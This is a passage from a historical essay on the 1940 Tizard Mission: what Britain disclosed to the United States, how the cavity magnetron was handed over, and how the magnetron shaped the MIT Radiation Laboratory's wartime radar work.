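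Hill's argument that staying ahead mattered more than secrecy did not apply to Enigma. A radar set still finds aircraft for some time after the enemy learns about it, but a broken cipher is useful only while the enemy trusts it. If Berlin had learned that Britain was reading Enigma, German signals officers could have changed the machine or its procedures, and Bletchley Park might have lost everything within days, with no newer method to fall back on.

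Churchill also thought that too many of his own officials knew about Enigma. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes a minute to Ismay of 16 October 1940 in which he was "astounded at the vast congregation" of British officials invited to study the decoded messages. He is therefore unlikely to have let Tizard tell a neutral government about Enigma.

Britain was still willing to work with the Americans on some codebreaking. Its approach to the US Navy, rejected in June, had proposed general co-operation on codes, above all Japanese ones. Both countries faced that problem, and Britain could work on it with the Americans without revealing its progress on the German machine. The other exclusions reflected ordinary military caution. When the War Cabinet set a general disclosure policy at the end of the year, it barred technical details closely connected with forthcoming operations. It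 also worried that American offices and factories lacked the security precautions that Britain had learned in fifteen months of war.

### What "without a guaranteed return" means

Britain gave up its secrets without a guaranteed return, as histories of the mission commonly say, but the documents of July and August show that it wanted something back. No one specified what Britain should receive for any item, and Tizard had orders not to bargain. But Lothian asked for a return in the opening note, Tizard had a duty to collect one, and the departments in London prepared lists of what they hoped to learn.

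Those lists were vague. The Admiralty asked for "reciprocal information" about radar and asdic. The Air authorities made about a dozen requests but named only one device, the Norden bombsight. Otherwise they asked in general terms about American radar, including work on centimetric waves, and about new aircraft and engines, anti-icing equipment, and guns with a calibre between half an inch and 22 millimetres. The Army did not know whether the Americans had a radar that could give anti-aircraft gunners an accurate bearing and elevation, but if they did, it wanted some sets to add to British production. It also asked about rockets, explosives and chemical warfare. British officials apparently assumed that the Americans had investigated much the same things as they had, and could not be much more specific.

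Britain's ignorance of American inventions is a strong argument for offering its secrets without demanding an equivalent for each. Barter requires each side to name what it wants, and Britain could name almost nothing except the Norden bombsight. If London had insisted on barter, it would have offered its best secrets for a bombsight that Roosevelt was refusing to share anyway, and it would not have known to ask for inventions it had never heard of. An open exchange lets the other side's experts point out what is useful.

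The lists also suggest that Britain wanted other things more than information. The Air authorities were more interested in American industry and future collaboration than in what the Americans already knew. Army officials wanted American firms to develop and make British radar equipment and its tubes. Britain had to disclose the technical details first, because the firms could not build the equipment without them. British ministers also hoped to draw the United States closer to the war. The War and Navy Departments could not have provided industrial production or closer American involvement in the war in direct exchange for technical information.

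Redescribing the mission as an exchange for technical and industrial help fits Tizard's purpose but not the terms, because the Americans accepted no obligation to provide that help. "Free gift" describes the terms but leaves out the purpose. Lothian's note describes the mission most exactly, as full disclosure followed by a request.

### The destroyers deal

At the same time, the British and American governments were negotiating an actual exchange. On 15 May Churchill had first asked Roosevelt to lend Britain forty or fifty old destroyers. In the first week of August Washington suggested trading them for bases in British territories in the western Atlantic. Churchill accepted on 3 August, on the understanding that Britain would receive destroyers and flying boats at once in return.

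The first British offer was modest. *The British Ambassador (Lothian) to President Roosevelt* lists facilities that Churchill would grant as "one of the elements in the possible deal about destroyers". American military aircraft could land in Jamaica, Trinidad and British Guiana. Pan American Airways, acting for the US government, could lease a plot of about 1,500 by 500 feet beside the Trinidad aerodrome and a square mile near Georgetown for a new aerodrome. US Army aircraft could make occasional training flights to Newfoundland. The final agreement gave the United States 99-year leases on sites for naval and air bases in eight territories.

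Roosevelt also wanted an assurance that the British fleet would never surrender or sink itself if Germany overran Britain. Churchill at first refused to include this in the deal. He told Lothian on 7 August that Britain had no intention of relieving the Americans of "any well-grounded anxieties on this point", because their fear of losing the fleet's protection worked in Britain's favour. On 15 August he agreed to repeat what he had already told Parliament about the fleet and to grant the leases, on condition that the ships came without delay. Churchill was clearly able to bargain, so he seems to have chosen not to when he approved Tizard's terms shortly before.

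On 22 August Churchill told Roosevelt that he had not contemplated "anything in the nature of a contract, bargain, or sale", which is hard to reconcile with his message of 15 August. He explains in his memoirs that Parliament would have bitterly opposed trading historic British territory for some obsolete ships, so he wanted to present the leases as a gift between friends and the destroyers as a separate act of American goodwill.

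American law did not allow a spontaneous gift of warships, which Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State, told Lothian was "utterly impossible". Before the President could transfer them, the Army's Chief of Staff or the Navy's General Board had to certify that the country's defence did not need them. They could do so only if the United States got something in exchange that added to its security, as the bases did.

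Churchill replied on 25 August, objecting to a contract. The United States would provide exactly fifty destroyers, but Britain would have to provide whatever facilities American experts judged necessary, in places from Newfoundland to British Guiana. If Britain refused a request after taking the destroyers, the Americans could accuse it of breaking its word. He suggested that Britain offer the facilities freely and that Roosevelt tell his admirals he could not accept them without giving something in return.

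The lawyers found a way to describe the deal as both a gift and a trade. In the notes that Secretary of State Hull exchanged with Lothian on 2 September (Hull 1940, *Destroyers for Bases Agreement*), Britain granted the leases in Newfoundland and Bermuda freely and the other six in exchange for the destroyers. This let Churchill tell the Commons that two friendly nations were helping each other, and Roosevelt tell Congress that he had made an excellent trade. Churchill remarked afterwards that he and Roosevelt had not contradicted each other.

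This episode is a reason to distrust the word "gift" in any public statement by the two leaders. Tizard's terms of reference are better evidence because they were secret, so Churchill could not have told Tizard not to bargain just to please Parliament or Congress.

Agreement on the destroyers and bases took weeks of argument over places, legal powers and wording, while the exchange of secrets needed an offer, an acceptance and some officers to arrange the meetings. The number of documents in the American government's published diplomatic papers for 1940 roughly reflects this difference. The Office of the Historian's *United Kingdom* lists 25 on the destroyers and bases and, separately, two on the exchange of secret technical information.

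Part of the reason is that secrets were harder to bargain over than ships. Each destroyer sent to Britain left the American fleet one ship smaller, so an admiral had to account for it. Britain still had the magnetron after Tizard gave one away, and lost only exclusive knowledge of it, which was hard to value and already threatened by inventors elsewhere. Churchill's objection to an undefined contract also applies more strongly to secrets. If he could not safely promise unspecified harbours, neither government could have drafted a contract for inventions that one of them had not yet heard about.

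Churchill offered asdic to the Americans in a telegram about destroyers while the Admiralty was preparing to let Tizard disclose it without asking for anything in return. The Americans would probably have received it either way, but the overlap shows that officials had not separated bargaining from free disclosure as neatly as the later files do.

The British government returned to bargaining in December 1940, when a committee of the three supply ministers drew up rules for telling the Americans about equipment. If Britain wanted an American firm to build something, the firm had to be given the information and a prototype. For other equipment, the committee thought Britain's attitude should depend on how the US government was behaving over supplies. Lothian had warned, in the last weeks of his life, that attempts to formalise the arrangements might look to the Americans like new obstacles.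 The rules lasted until January 1941, when Roosevelt sent Congress the Lend-Lease Bill, which would let him supply Britain without immediate payment. The British government then dropped every restriction except those on imminent operations and on devices or ideas not yet developed enough to share.

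## What Britain disclosed and what the Americans gave back, August to November 1940

Tizard and Pearce, the RAF officer, left Britain by flying boat on 14 August 1940, ahead of the rest of the mission, and reached Ottawa the next day. Redhead, who gives the fullest dated itinerary, describes several days of meetings there with C. J. MacKenzie, the acting president of Canada's National Research Council. The prime minister, Mackenzie King, gave Tizard dinner on a country estate. King promised to mention the mission to Roosevelt, whom he was meeting the next day, but there is no record that he did. Tizard reached Washington on 22 August. London had given him no staff, so MacKenzie lent him two of his own secretaries. Redhead places the mission's office in the British embassy and WETA places it in the nearby Shoreham Hotel, but the secret papers stayed locked up at the embassy.

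The rest of the party brought those papers by sea in a black metal deed box, along with films, blueprints and the magnetron, which was No. 12 in Megaw's series. Security on the way was erratic. Bowen kept the box under his hotel bed in London, and the next morning it went to Euston station on the roof of a taxi. A porter there carried it off so briskly that Bowen nearly lost sight of it. At Liverpool an army escort took over. The *Duchess of Richmond* sailed at the end of August, carrying more than a thousand sailors who were to man the old American destroyers, although the two governments did not formally agree the transfer until they exchanged notes on 2 September.

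German submarines were sinking ships in the Atlantic that summer. If one had sunk the *Duchess of Richmond*, the mission would have lost its best exhibit, tube No. 12, but Britain would still have had the design, because Megaw had finished a second eight-cavity tube, No. 13, in the same week. The ship docked at Halifax on 6 September. The box went straight to Washington, while Bowen and Cockcroft stopped in Ottawa and joined the others on the 11th.

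### Guarded talks in Washington

American officers, like many officials in London, doubted that they had much to learn from the other side. Admiral Harold Bowen, who ran the US Naval Research Laboratory, had put his doubts in a letter of 26 July. *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981), a history of the laboratory's radar work, quotes the letter at length. Bowen thought the British were probably plotting aircraft by taking radio bearings from several stations. He did not find it credible that a country so backward in naval engineering had made outstanding progress in two other fields. He was partly right about the bearings, since the RAF did use direction finders to follow its own fighters, which sent out coded signals for the purpose.

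He also wrote in his letter that before 1939 the British had made "determined efforts" to trade their submarine detection devices for American radar, and that the Navy Department had told them to go through diplomatic channels.

Army planners suspected that the whole offer was "aimed at getting full information in regard to our airplane detector", which they believed was much more efficient than anything the British had. *Signal Corps The Emergency* (2024), a repost of a 1950s official history of the Army branch that built its radar, quotes their view. According to Tizard's notes, Watson-Watt had been telling him in London that the Americans could teach Britain nothing, that Britain would get much the worst of the bargain, and that British production facilities would be greater than American ones by the end of the year. Tizard answered that this would be the first time in history.

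Tizard met Admiral Bowen and his engineers on 30 August and the Army on 2 September. Fowler, the physicist who had gone to Ottawa as liaison officer, joined him at the Army meeting in the office of General Joseph Mauborgne, the Chief Signal Officer. Neither American service had yet authorised full disclosure. The men began by discussing facsimile machines, teleprinters and speech scramblers, and soon turned to the fact that both countries were detecting aircraft by radio echo. This was hardly a secret by then, since the German warship *Graf Spee* had carried radar and Britain had shared much of its own work with French scientists, whose country Germany had since defeated.

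Tizard then described a British airborne radar set for finding ships. It sent out pulses at a wavelength of 1.5 metres and could detect a surfaced submarine at five miles and a battleship at up to forty. About fifty sets were in service. The Americans were impressed. They had tried to build airborne radar by comparing a continuous radio wave with its reflection, but the results had been disappointing and they were only now turning to pulses. Lieutenant Colonel Hugh Mitchell, one of the Americans, explained that much shorter waves would need a small, powerful tube, which nobody had fully developed.

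The Army's historian remarks that this must have fascinated Tizard and Fowler, since they had brought such a tube with them. By Redhead's dates, though, the tube was still at sea, four days from Halifax. Tizard knew it was coming but could not yet show it.

The Army soon became more open. Mauborgne wrote to Miles, the head of Army intelligence, the next day and got a reply the day after. When the two sides met again, at the Army's Aircraft Radio Laboratory in Ohio, the Signal Corps had permission to reveal practically everything, including instrument landing, methods of bombing through cloud, altimeters, sound ranging, artillery spotting and even its work on "death rays".

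The guarded start still did harm, at least to the Signal Corps. The British had spoken more fully than their hosts, and they had not needed to make clear how much of what they described already existed. *Signal Corps The Emergency* argues that this left a lasting impression, which it considers unfair, of American Army equipment as late, inadequate and derivative. Its historian was defending the branch he was writing about, but his comparison is specific. Both countries had pulse radar on the ground for early warning, gun-laying and searchlight control. American searchlight control was probably better, and neither gun-laying set was good. The British warning sets gave a sharper picture and some idea of a target's height, while the American ones were mobile.

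### The US Navy's radar

The full mission opened its talks with the American services on 10 September, and radar was the main subject. Two days later Bowen, Cockcroft and two others went to the Naval Research Laboratory, on the edge of Washington, where engineers demonstrated their equipment and the two sides exchanged thick folders of technical data. According to popular accounts, the British discovered at about this time that the CXAM, the US Navy's new ship radar, was virtually identical to Chain Home.

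Chain Home and the American CXAM both detected aircraft at long range by timing the echoes of radio pulses, and the British had not expected to find that the Americans had developed this method independently. But Chain Home used wavelengths of 10 metres or more and needed masts 100 metres high, while the CXAM worked at about 1.5 metres, which allowed an antenna small enough for a ship. In early October the laboratory's engineers drew up a table of British and American sets. They matched the CXAM with Type 279, a British naval radar, and judged the performance of the two comparable. They listed "None" as the American equivalent of Chain Home, but noted that a CXAM could be used on shore.

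The same table shows a large gap in numbers between the two countries. Britain had 26 Chain Home stations, with ten more under construction for its west coast, and between 75 and 100 Type 279 sets. The US Navy was installing its first six CXAMs. About 500 British engineers were developing radar, with assistants and laboratories to match. The Naval Research Laboratory had increased its radar staff from five to eighteen in the previous year and a half, and regarded that increase as giving radar priority.

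The Navy's engineers gave two reasons for the gap. Britain was at war, and the British were willing to put equipment into service before they had finished developing it, whereas the US Navy was generally reluctant to accept anything "short of perfection". Watson-Watt's rule was to give the forces the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. Edward Bowen later thought the mission influenced the American services mainly through this kind of message, which persuaded admirals and generals that radar was a weapon they had to have.

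### The disclosure of the magnetron

Bowen and Cockcroft did not disclose the magnetron at once. Bowen recalled in his memoirs that they only hinted at it for the first few weeks of the mission, but the delay was about a week, since the two men did not reach Washington until 11 September. Tizard's instructions ruled out bargaining, and there is no sign that his colleagues were withholding it to get something in return, but they did find out what the Americans had at a wavelength of 10 centimetres before disclosing it.

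The disclosure of the cavity magnetron is usually dated to 19 September. Redhead calls that evening the first time the secret was revealed to any American or Canadian. But Allison, working from Navy files, cites a memorandum of 17 September for a detailed discussion of the tube at the Naval Research Laboratory, though nobody switched it on. The memorandum was written at the time, while E. G. Bowen's account was written decades later, so the Navy probably knew about the magnetron two days before the usual date. If so, it cannot have been news to everybody in the room on the 19th, because the Navy's Admiral Harold Bowen was there.

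The meeting of 19 September still mattered more, because of who else attended. The host was Alfred Loomis, a wealthy financier and amateur physicist who had just become chairman of the NDRC's Microwave Committee. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also attended, as did Admiral Bowen and Carroll Wilson of the NDRC. Cockcroft and E. G. Bowen brought J. T. Henderson, Canada's leading radar scientist. Loomis and Compton had surveyed American work on centimetric waves earlier in the year, and the US Navy had an experimental 10-centimetre radar, but none of this work had a powerful enough transmitter. Cockcroft and E. G. Bowen showed them a tube that produced 10 kilowatts.

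Accounts differ on where the British showed the Americans the magnetron on 19 September. Redhead places the meeting in Loomis's apartment in Washington, and WETA places it at the city's Wardman Park Hotel. Both could be right if Loomis was living at the hotel. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* places it in Loomis's apartment in New York and has Bowen running the tube at about 15 kilowatts. This version seems to combine three events. The tube was shown but not run on 19 September, the next meeting took place at Loomis's house in Tuxedo Park, New York State, and 15 kilowatts is Bowen's estimate from the first American test, which came more than two weeks after the 19 September meeting.

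The British showed the tube again at Tuxedo Park over the weekend of 28 and 29 September, this time with the drawings and construction details. The guests included Edward Bowles of MIT, Charles Lauritsen of the California Institute of Technology and Hugh Willis, the research director of Sperry. Bowen remembered that they found it hard to believe so small a device could produce so much power. They agreed that if it worked as the British said, the Microwave Committee would immediately pay Bell Telephone Laboratories to make copies.

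Loomis reported to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson wrote in his diary that the United States could now start two years ahead of where it had been, and was getting "infinitely more from the British than we could give them".

### The test at Bell and the extra cavities

On 3 October Bowen and Cockcroft met five of Bell's vacuum tube experts in New York. One of them was A. L. Samuel, who had filed a patent in 1934 for a magnetron with four cavities, apparently the earliest of its kind. His design needed a large coil around the tube to supply the magnetic field, which limited the field's strength. Bell had employed Samuel for years without knowing what the device could do, and it had not led to a radar transmitter.

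The first American run took place on Sunday 6 October at Bell's laboratory in Whippany, New Jersey. Some popular accounts place it at a General Electric laboratory in the same state, but Redhead, Allison and Ciardiello all name Bell. The mistake may come from the name of the tube's British maker, GEC. When the engineers switched the tube on, a glowing discharge about an inch long appeared at the output terminal. Bowen put the power at 15 kilowatts. The Bell engineer F. B. Llewellyn remembered about 10 kilowatts, five times the output of the tubes in Bell's existing radar, at more than four times the frequency.

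The next day Mervin Kelly, Bell's director, telephoned Bowen in some agitation and asked him to come back to New York. Bell's staff had X-rayed the magnetron and counted eight cavities, but the British drawings showed six. They reasonably suspected a trick. An ally who wanted credit for sharing a secret without really giving it up might hand over a working sample to prove the device was possible, along with drawings of something else.

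Bowen had no explanation, so he contacted Megaw at Wembley. Megaw was also puzzled at first. As Bowen told the story, he then remembered that the first ten tubes had six cavities, the eleventh had seven and did not work, and the twelfth had eight, and that he had forgotten to have the drawings changed.

This account makes the tube sound like the product of a whim, which Ciardiello disputes. He relies on the diary of Clifford Paterson, who directed the Wembley laboratories, and on an internal report by Megaw. In his reconstruction, the eight cavities were part of Megaw's planned redesign for a permanent magnet, and a committee meeting on 17 July asked for samples. Tubes 12 and 13 ran on the bench on 4 or 5 August, and officials approved the new design on the 6th. Bowen picked No. 12 on the 7th, but the folder that went with it contained drawings of the design that had been replaced the evening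 before. Some of Ciardiello's dates are inferences, but his documents date from 1940, while Bowen's book appeared in 1987.

Bell's engineers had seen the No. 12 sample work, so they could copy it whatever the drawings showed, and the NDRC ordered thirty. If Britain had sent only documents, as it might well have done with a laboratory device, nobody would have noticed that they were the wrong ones until somebody had built the tube.

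### The mission's account of 28 October

Tizard left the United States on 2 October. On 28 October the mission's staff wrote an account of everything they had told the Americans, and Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, kept a copy in his diaries. According to its preamble, the US Army and Navy had sent long lists of questions through Pirie, the British air attaché, before the mission sailed. American officers had therefore been much more definite about what they wanted from Britain than the British had been about what they wanted from America. The mission thought it had covered every subject on the lists, and it grouped what it had disclosed under twelve headings.

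| Heading | Supplied by 28 October | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft armament | Handbooks and installation drawings for power-driven gun turrets; ten reports on ammunition trials | Two sample turrets with a mechanic; production drawings |
| Air defence methods | Samples of devices for bringing down aircraft with balloons, kites and rockets | More on the rocket scheme |
| Anti-aircraft gunnery | Data on the 3.7-inch gun; handbooks for the 40 mm Bofors gun; handbooks on radar control of guns | One gun of each type with its crew; production drawings for the Bofors |
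| Anti-submarine measures | A complete description of asdic; invitations to inspect it at Ottawa and watch it working at Halifax | Special equipment for the US Navy to test |
| Chemical warfare | A briefing by Canadian researchers | A scientist from London; a secret handbook |
| Aircraft engines | Reports on two-stroke engines, gas turbines and jet propulsion | |
| Explosives | Introductions to Canadian and British officials | An expert, on offer |
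| Influence (proximity) fuzes | Reports on photoelectric, acoustic and radio types | Sample bombs and rockets |
| Gliding torpedoes | Particulars and a film | |
| Navigation | RAF methods; a captured German compass | |
| Ordnance | Details of anti-tank guns, including new types | |
| Radio detection | Radar on land, in ships and in aircraft; the newest tubes for very short waves | Airborne, naval and gun-laying sets for American trials |

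The account does not mention the cavity magnetron by name. It must be among the "most recently developed radio valves for very low wave lengths" that the mission listed as exhibited, near the end of the last heading. A kite barrage gets as much space. The staff may have been vague on purpose, but they had also arranged the account to answer American questions, and no American had known to ask for a magnetron. The Americans received the magnetron, the most valuable item in the exchange, only because the British were free to offer things they had not been asked for.

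An accompanying log of written requests shows how well the arrangement worked. On 4 October the Army asked about proximity fuzes for bombs, and five days later it had seven reports. On 27 September the Navy asked for one example of each of the two main British gun turrets, and London had approved the request by 14 October. Other requests stalled. On 13 September an American officer asked how the BBC ran several transmitters as a single group. The mission referred the question to Pirie's office, which sent it back, advising that the Americans ask through their own attaché in London. On 26 October the mission was still writing to London about it.

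The Navy also wanted complete manufacturing drawings for the Boulton Paul turret. In a reply the Americans received on 17 October, the British said that there were between 1,500 and 2,000 drawings and that they could send none until the patent questions were settled. Eleven days later the mission's summary promised that "full production drawings are to be supplied", without mentioning patents. Either the patent questions had been settled by then or the summary was optimistic.

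Britain could hand over the magnetron, its most secret radar tube, in a weekend, but not the plans of a turret already flying in its bombers and fighters. The magnetron may have moved faster because the government had paid for the work and a small group of officials controlled it. The turret belonged to a private company with a market to protect. Making a turret also took a couple of thousand drawings, while the magnetron took a single sample and a folder.

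Britain disclosed little in some areas, even where the account describes the disclosure as complete. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American government's aviation research body, received reports on jet propulsion, but Bush later recalled that Tizard had told him little about the British approach and seemed not to know the details himself. Serious American interest in the British jet engine began the following summer. On explosives, the mission did little more than make introductions.

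By late October the staff in Washington were passing the harder requests to Cockcroft in Ottawa and asking him to send them by air to Tizard in London, who could hurry the departments along. This arrangement was weak because Tizard, according to Bournemouth University, had returned on 8 October to find that his job no longer existed.

### What Britain received

The United States refused to give Britain the Norden bombsight. Roosevelt apologised to Tizard and said that Britain could have it only if somebody could show that the Germans already had something similar. Hermann Lang had already given the Germans drawings of the sight, but nobody at the meeting could prove it. Tizard took the refusal calmly because he thought other American technology would be more useful. He asked for the sight's outside dimensions so that British bombers could be ready for it if the policy changed. The US Navy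 also withheld some devices still under development.

The Americans seem to have held nothing back about radar once they started sharing. Allison found no sign in the Navy's files that it had withheld anything, and the British sent home complete descriptions of most of the Naval Research Laboratory's sets for study. They found no radically new invention in the sets, but they learned a good deal about design.

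The British were most interested in the CXAM's duplexer, a fast switch that lets one antenna both transmit and receive. The outgoing pulse is strong enough to wreck the receiver, so the duplexer disconnects the receiver while the pulse leaves. It must then reconnect it in time for the echo, which takes only two millionths of a second to return from a target 300 metres away. No British radar in service had a duplexer. Edward Bowen later said that British engineers had built a crude version but had not used it, because their way of fixing a target's position needed several antennas anyway. Centimetric radar for night fighters gave them a reason to use one, since a fighter's nose has room for one dish but hardly for two.

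Britain was ahead in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It was already supplying its forces with sets that picked up a radar signal and sent back a distinctive version of it, although engineers were still developing them. The US Navy had only an early design, worked out with General Electric, but it used separate frequencies from the radar's and so could work alongside any type of radar. The Americans also had an airborne radar altimeter, which the British did not. The tour of company laboratories showed Bowen and Cockcroft how much Bell and General Electric could contribute to 10-centimetre receivers. Britain's own tube for these receivers had first run successfully only in July.

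In a letter to the Secretary of the Navy on 4 October, which Allison quotes, the Naval Research Laboratory judged that the US Navy had so far gained more from the exchange than the British had. Admiral Bowen, who wrote the letter, had something to gain from that conclusion, because a large British lead supported his plan for reorganizing the Navy's radar work. Three days later he proposed that a single officer attached to his laboratory should run all the Navy's radar development, and on 8 November he got the job himself, over the objections of the Bureau of Ships. Still, Bowen had refused to believe in British radar in July and was now using it to demand more money and staff, and the figures in his table of sets in service do not depend on his opinion. Stimson's "infinitely more" came second-hand from Loomis, who was excited, but Stimson had no budget dispute to win.

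*Signal Corps The Emergency* puts the two countries at "approximately equivalent spots" in 1940, with Britain a milestone or so ahead after eleven months of war. The historian disputes Baxter's remark about the "most valuable cargo", which he thinks Baxter made "in an unguarded moment", but agrees that the magnetron was the greatest single contribution to radar. In a post-war statement that navyhistory.au reproduces, Tizard said that the Americans had invented radar at about the same time as the British but were "far behind in its practical applications".

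These judgements conflict less than they first appear to. At wavelengths of a metre or more, the two countries had designs of similar quality, and Britain's advantage lay in numbers and experience. In airborne radar, Britain had working sets and the United States had almost nothing. By 28 October Britain had sent over one of its ship-finding sets for a US flying boat, and a British representative was helping to prepare the aircraft. At 10 centimetres, Britain had the one component that everyone else lacked. By November 1940 the Americans had clearly received more information than they had given. They withheld the bombsight, but the Army and Navy were by then open about nearly everything else, so the main reason for the imbalance was that the Americans had less to give in the fields that mattered most.

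Watson-Watt had therefore been right that Britain would give more technical knowledge than it got. He was wrong that the Americans had nothing to teach, and very wrong about production. But Britain had come mainly for production, and the mission had achieved little on that so far. The British were already paying for American factories in the ordinary way. A Treasury statement of 28 October, also in Morgenthau's diaries, puts British orders at $1.6 billion by the start of the month, including $237 million for expanding plants and similar costs. It lists British technical information among the benefits the United States was getting besides the money.

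There was no comparable programme for centimetric radar. In late September Tizard recognised that financial barriers still stood in the way of large-scale American help, and he turned to Canada. C. D. Howe, the Canadian Minister of Munitions and Supply, agreed on 27 September that Canada would make radar sets and the tubes for them. On 20 October Cockcroft and most of the party returned to Ottawa with magnetron No. 12, and four days later they briefed the Canadian War Cabinet. The Canadian government, which had refused money for radar in 1939, was now eager to spend. The mission left the magnetron with the National Research Council, whose staff X-rayed it again so that Northern Electric could copy it. Brigadier Wallace stayed behind to run the council's radio work.

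Bell was making thirty copies for American researchers. By 2 December it had delivered five, all to the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT.

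## What the magnetron became in American hands, October 1940 to 1945

Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968) records that Tizard's colleagues helped create the Radiation Laboratory. They urged the NDRC to specialise in centimetric waves, to set up a large laboratory staffed from both universities and industry, as Britain had done, and to begin with a radar for night fighters. The Microwave Committee adopted this programme on 18 October 1940 and voted unanimously to put the laboratory at MIT.

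### A laboratory in seven weeks

The NDRC had no power to build laboratories, but it could pay another institution to run one. It considered the Carnegie Institution, an airfield in Washington and spare space at Bell before choosing MIT. Academic scientists would join a university more readily, MIT was near the sea and Boston's airport, and nearly twenty of its staff already worked on centimetric waves. Loomis provided the first money, according to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* (2015). Research began on 10 November, 52 days after the meeting with Loomis on 19 September, but the government did not sign the contract until February. The name "Radiation Laboratory" was a cover, since "radiation" suggested academic physics with no military use.

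Ernest Lawrence, the Californian physicist who had invented the cyclotron, recruited many of the first staff, including the director, Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester. Edward Bowen stayed on as British liaison officer and outlined the specification for the night-fighter radar.

That radar was the first of three projects. The second was a radar accurate enough to aim anti-aircraft guns. The third, a long-range navigation system that became known as Loran, did not depend on the magnetron. Loomis proposed it in October 1940. Two shore stations send out synchronised pulses, and a ship or aircraft measures the interval between their arrivals. If one pulse arrives a thousandth of a second before the other, the receiver is 300 kilometres nearer to that station, and all the points with that difference lie on a single curve. A second pair of stations gives a second curve, and the navigator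 is where the two cross. Britain was developing a system called Gee on the same principle. Loran had a longer range, about 700 miles by day and 1,400 at night, and operated regularly from October 1942. The RAF later used a version of it on about 22,000 bombing sorties.

On 4 January 1941, two days ahead of schedule, the laboratory's first radar picked up the Boston skyline from an MIT roof. It could not detect aircraft until 7 February, when it tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles. By 10 March a set was flying in an old bomber and detecting other aircraft up to five miles away. In June the Americans sent a set to England, where it performed about as well as the British one. The American transmitter was more powerful, the British receiver was more sensitive, and engineers got good results by combining them.

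The laboratory began with 30 physicists, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It had 450 staff at the start of 1942, more than 1,700 at the end of that year and about 2,700 a year later, and it peaked at nearly 4,000. AIP credits it with over 100 radar systems. Baxter's count of about 150 includes systems it only helped to produce.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $141 million | Government allocation to the NDRC's radar division |
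| All American radar | $3 billion | Deliveries to the services up to July 1945 |
| Share with NDRC involvement | More than half | Same period |
| Sets built by the laboratory and its model shop | $25 million | Urgent small orders |

All these figures come from Baxter. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* says that the laboratory "constructed $1.5 billion worth of radar". That is a reasonable estimate for the radar it designed, but companies such as Western Electric, Philco, Raytheon and General Electric built nearly all of it. By June 1943 they had delivered almost 6,000 sets of the laboratory's design and had orders for 22,000 more. The research cost a little less than a tenth of the value of the equipment.

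These numbers are from the later part of the war. No American centimetric set was in use at the end of 1941, more than a year after the magnetron arrived. By then the Royal Navy had been fitting its own 10-centimetre radar to escort ships for months.

### Night fighters

Britain gave the Americans a working night-fighter radar as well as the means to make a better one. In November 1940 engineers mounted a British 1.5-metre set, the Mark IV, in an American Douglas A-20 and showed it to the Army Air Corps, which immediately decided to have it copied. *Tizard Mission introduces Airborne Radar to the U.S* gives the specifications of the copy, the SCR-540, and its successors. From an altitude of 20,000 feet, the SCR-540 could detect a bomber at 6,000 yards, but like all metre-wave sets it could not detect anything farther away than the aircraft's height above the ground. Western Electric delivered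 it in 1942, and its first confirmed victory came over Guadalcanal in April 1943.

The centimetric successors searched the sky with a dish that spun about a vertical axis while it nodded up and down, so that the beam swept out a stack of horizontal strips. British engineers had thought of this method early in 1940 but chose a simpler scan because they could not find a good way to feed centimetric power into a spinning dish. The Radiation Laboratory solved the problem by March 1941. On the first production model, the SCR-520, the dish turned six times a second and tilted by 30 degrees a second, or 5 degrees per turn. Because the beam was 10 degrees wide, the strips overlapped.

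The SCR-520 was of little use to Britain. The RAF asked for ten early sets for its Beaufighter night fighters, but the British cancelled the request because the equipment was too bulky and needed too much power. Western Electric made only 108, at $17,765 each, and converted most of them to search for ships. The next version, the SCR-720, weighed 415 pounds instead of 477 and could detect a bomber at 17,000 yards from 10,000 feet, about five times the range of a metre-wave set at that height.

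The RAF wanted the SCR-720 because of "window", strips of metallised paper that bombers could drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. British commanders hesitated to use it over Germany, since the Germans could easily copy it and tests in September 1942 had shown that it made the RAF's own centimetric night-fighter radar almost useless. An SCR-720 arrived in December. Operators found they could still pick out an aircraft among the strips by switching quickly between range settings. Britain ordered 2,900 sets, and its bombers began dropping window in July 1943.

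Deliveries of the SCR-720 were late. The first fully operational set reached the RAF at the end of January 1944, the month German bombers began dropping their own strips over England. Two squadrons had the radar by the end of February. That month they made sixty contacts but only seven successful interceptions, mainly because many of the raiders were fast fighter-bombers that the RAF's Mosquitoes could barely catch. The SCR-720 therefore helped Britain more by making it safer to use window than by helping to shoot down aircraft. The RAF kept it in front-line service well into the 1950s.

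### U-boats

The Radiation Laboratory's night-fighter radar was also good at finding ships. In the spring of 1941, soon after its first flight, it got strong echoes from a surfaced submarine three miles away. The Luftwaffe had lost the Battle of Britain, so interest in night fighters was declining, and U-boats were sinking more ships. The laboratory adapted the radar for use on ships, and in May 1941 the destroyer *Semmes* became the first ship to carry a centimetric radar with a map-like display. Raytheon's production version, the SG, became one of the most widely used naval radars of the war.

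On 1 April 1942 a US Army B-18 with a hand-built radar set detected a U-boat eleven miles away, flew to it and bombed it. The laboratory was also equipping long-range Liberator bombers that the United States was supplying to Britain. The first Liberator crossed the Atlantic in March 1942 for tests in Northern Ireland. The laboratory's model shop then hurriedly made seventeen sets, and fourteen went to the British between August and December. These sets were the quickest benefit Britain received from sharing the magnetron. They were for use over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic.

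From the late summer of 1942, U-boats carried receivers that warned them of the RAF's 1.5-metre radar in time to dive. Centimetric radar mattered against U-boats because their receivers did not respond to 10 centimetres. Sceptics had raised the danger of such countermeasures in 1940, and Britain's secrecy about the new wavelength gave its aircraft several months of surprise.

In May 1943 Germany lost 41 U-boats and withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic convoy routes. American radar does not deserve most of the credit. British factories made many of the centimetric sets, and the Allies also had more long-range aircraft, escort carriers, better weapons and decoded German messages. Vannevar Bush, who as head of the NDRC had every reason to praise radar, listed rockets, magnetic detection, homing torpedoes and forward-thrown depth charges when he explained in a 1968 foreword to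 Baxter's history how the Allies managed to "squeak through". The fourteen sets were few, but they arrived when Britain had hardly any centimetric radar in its own aircraft.

### The SCR-584

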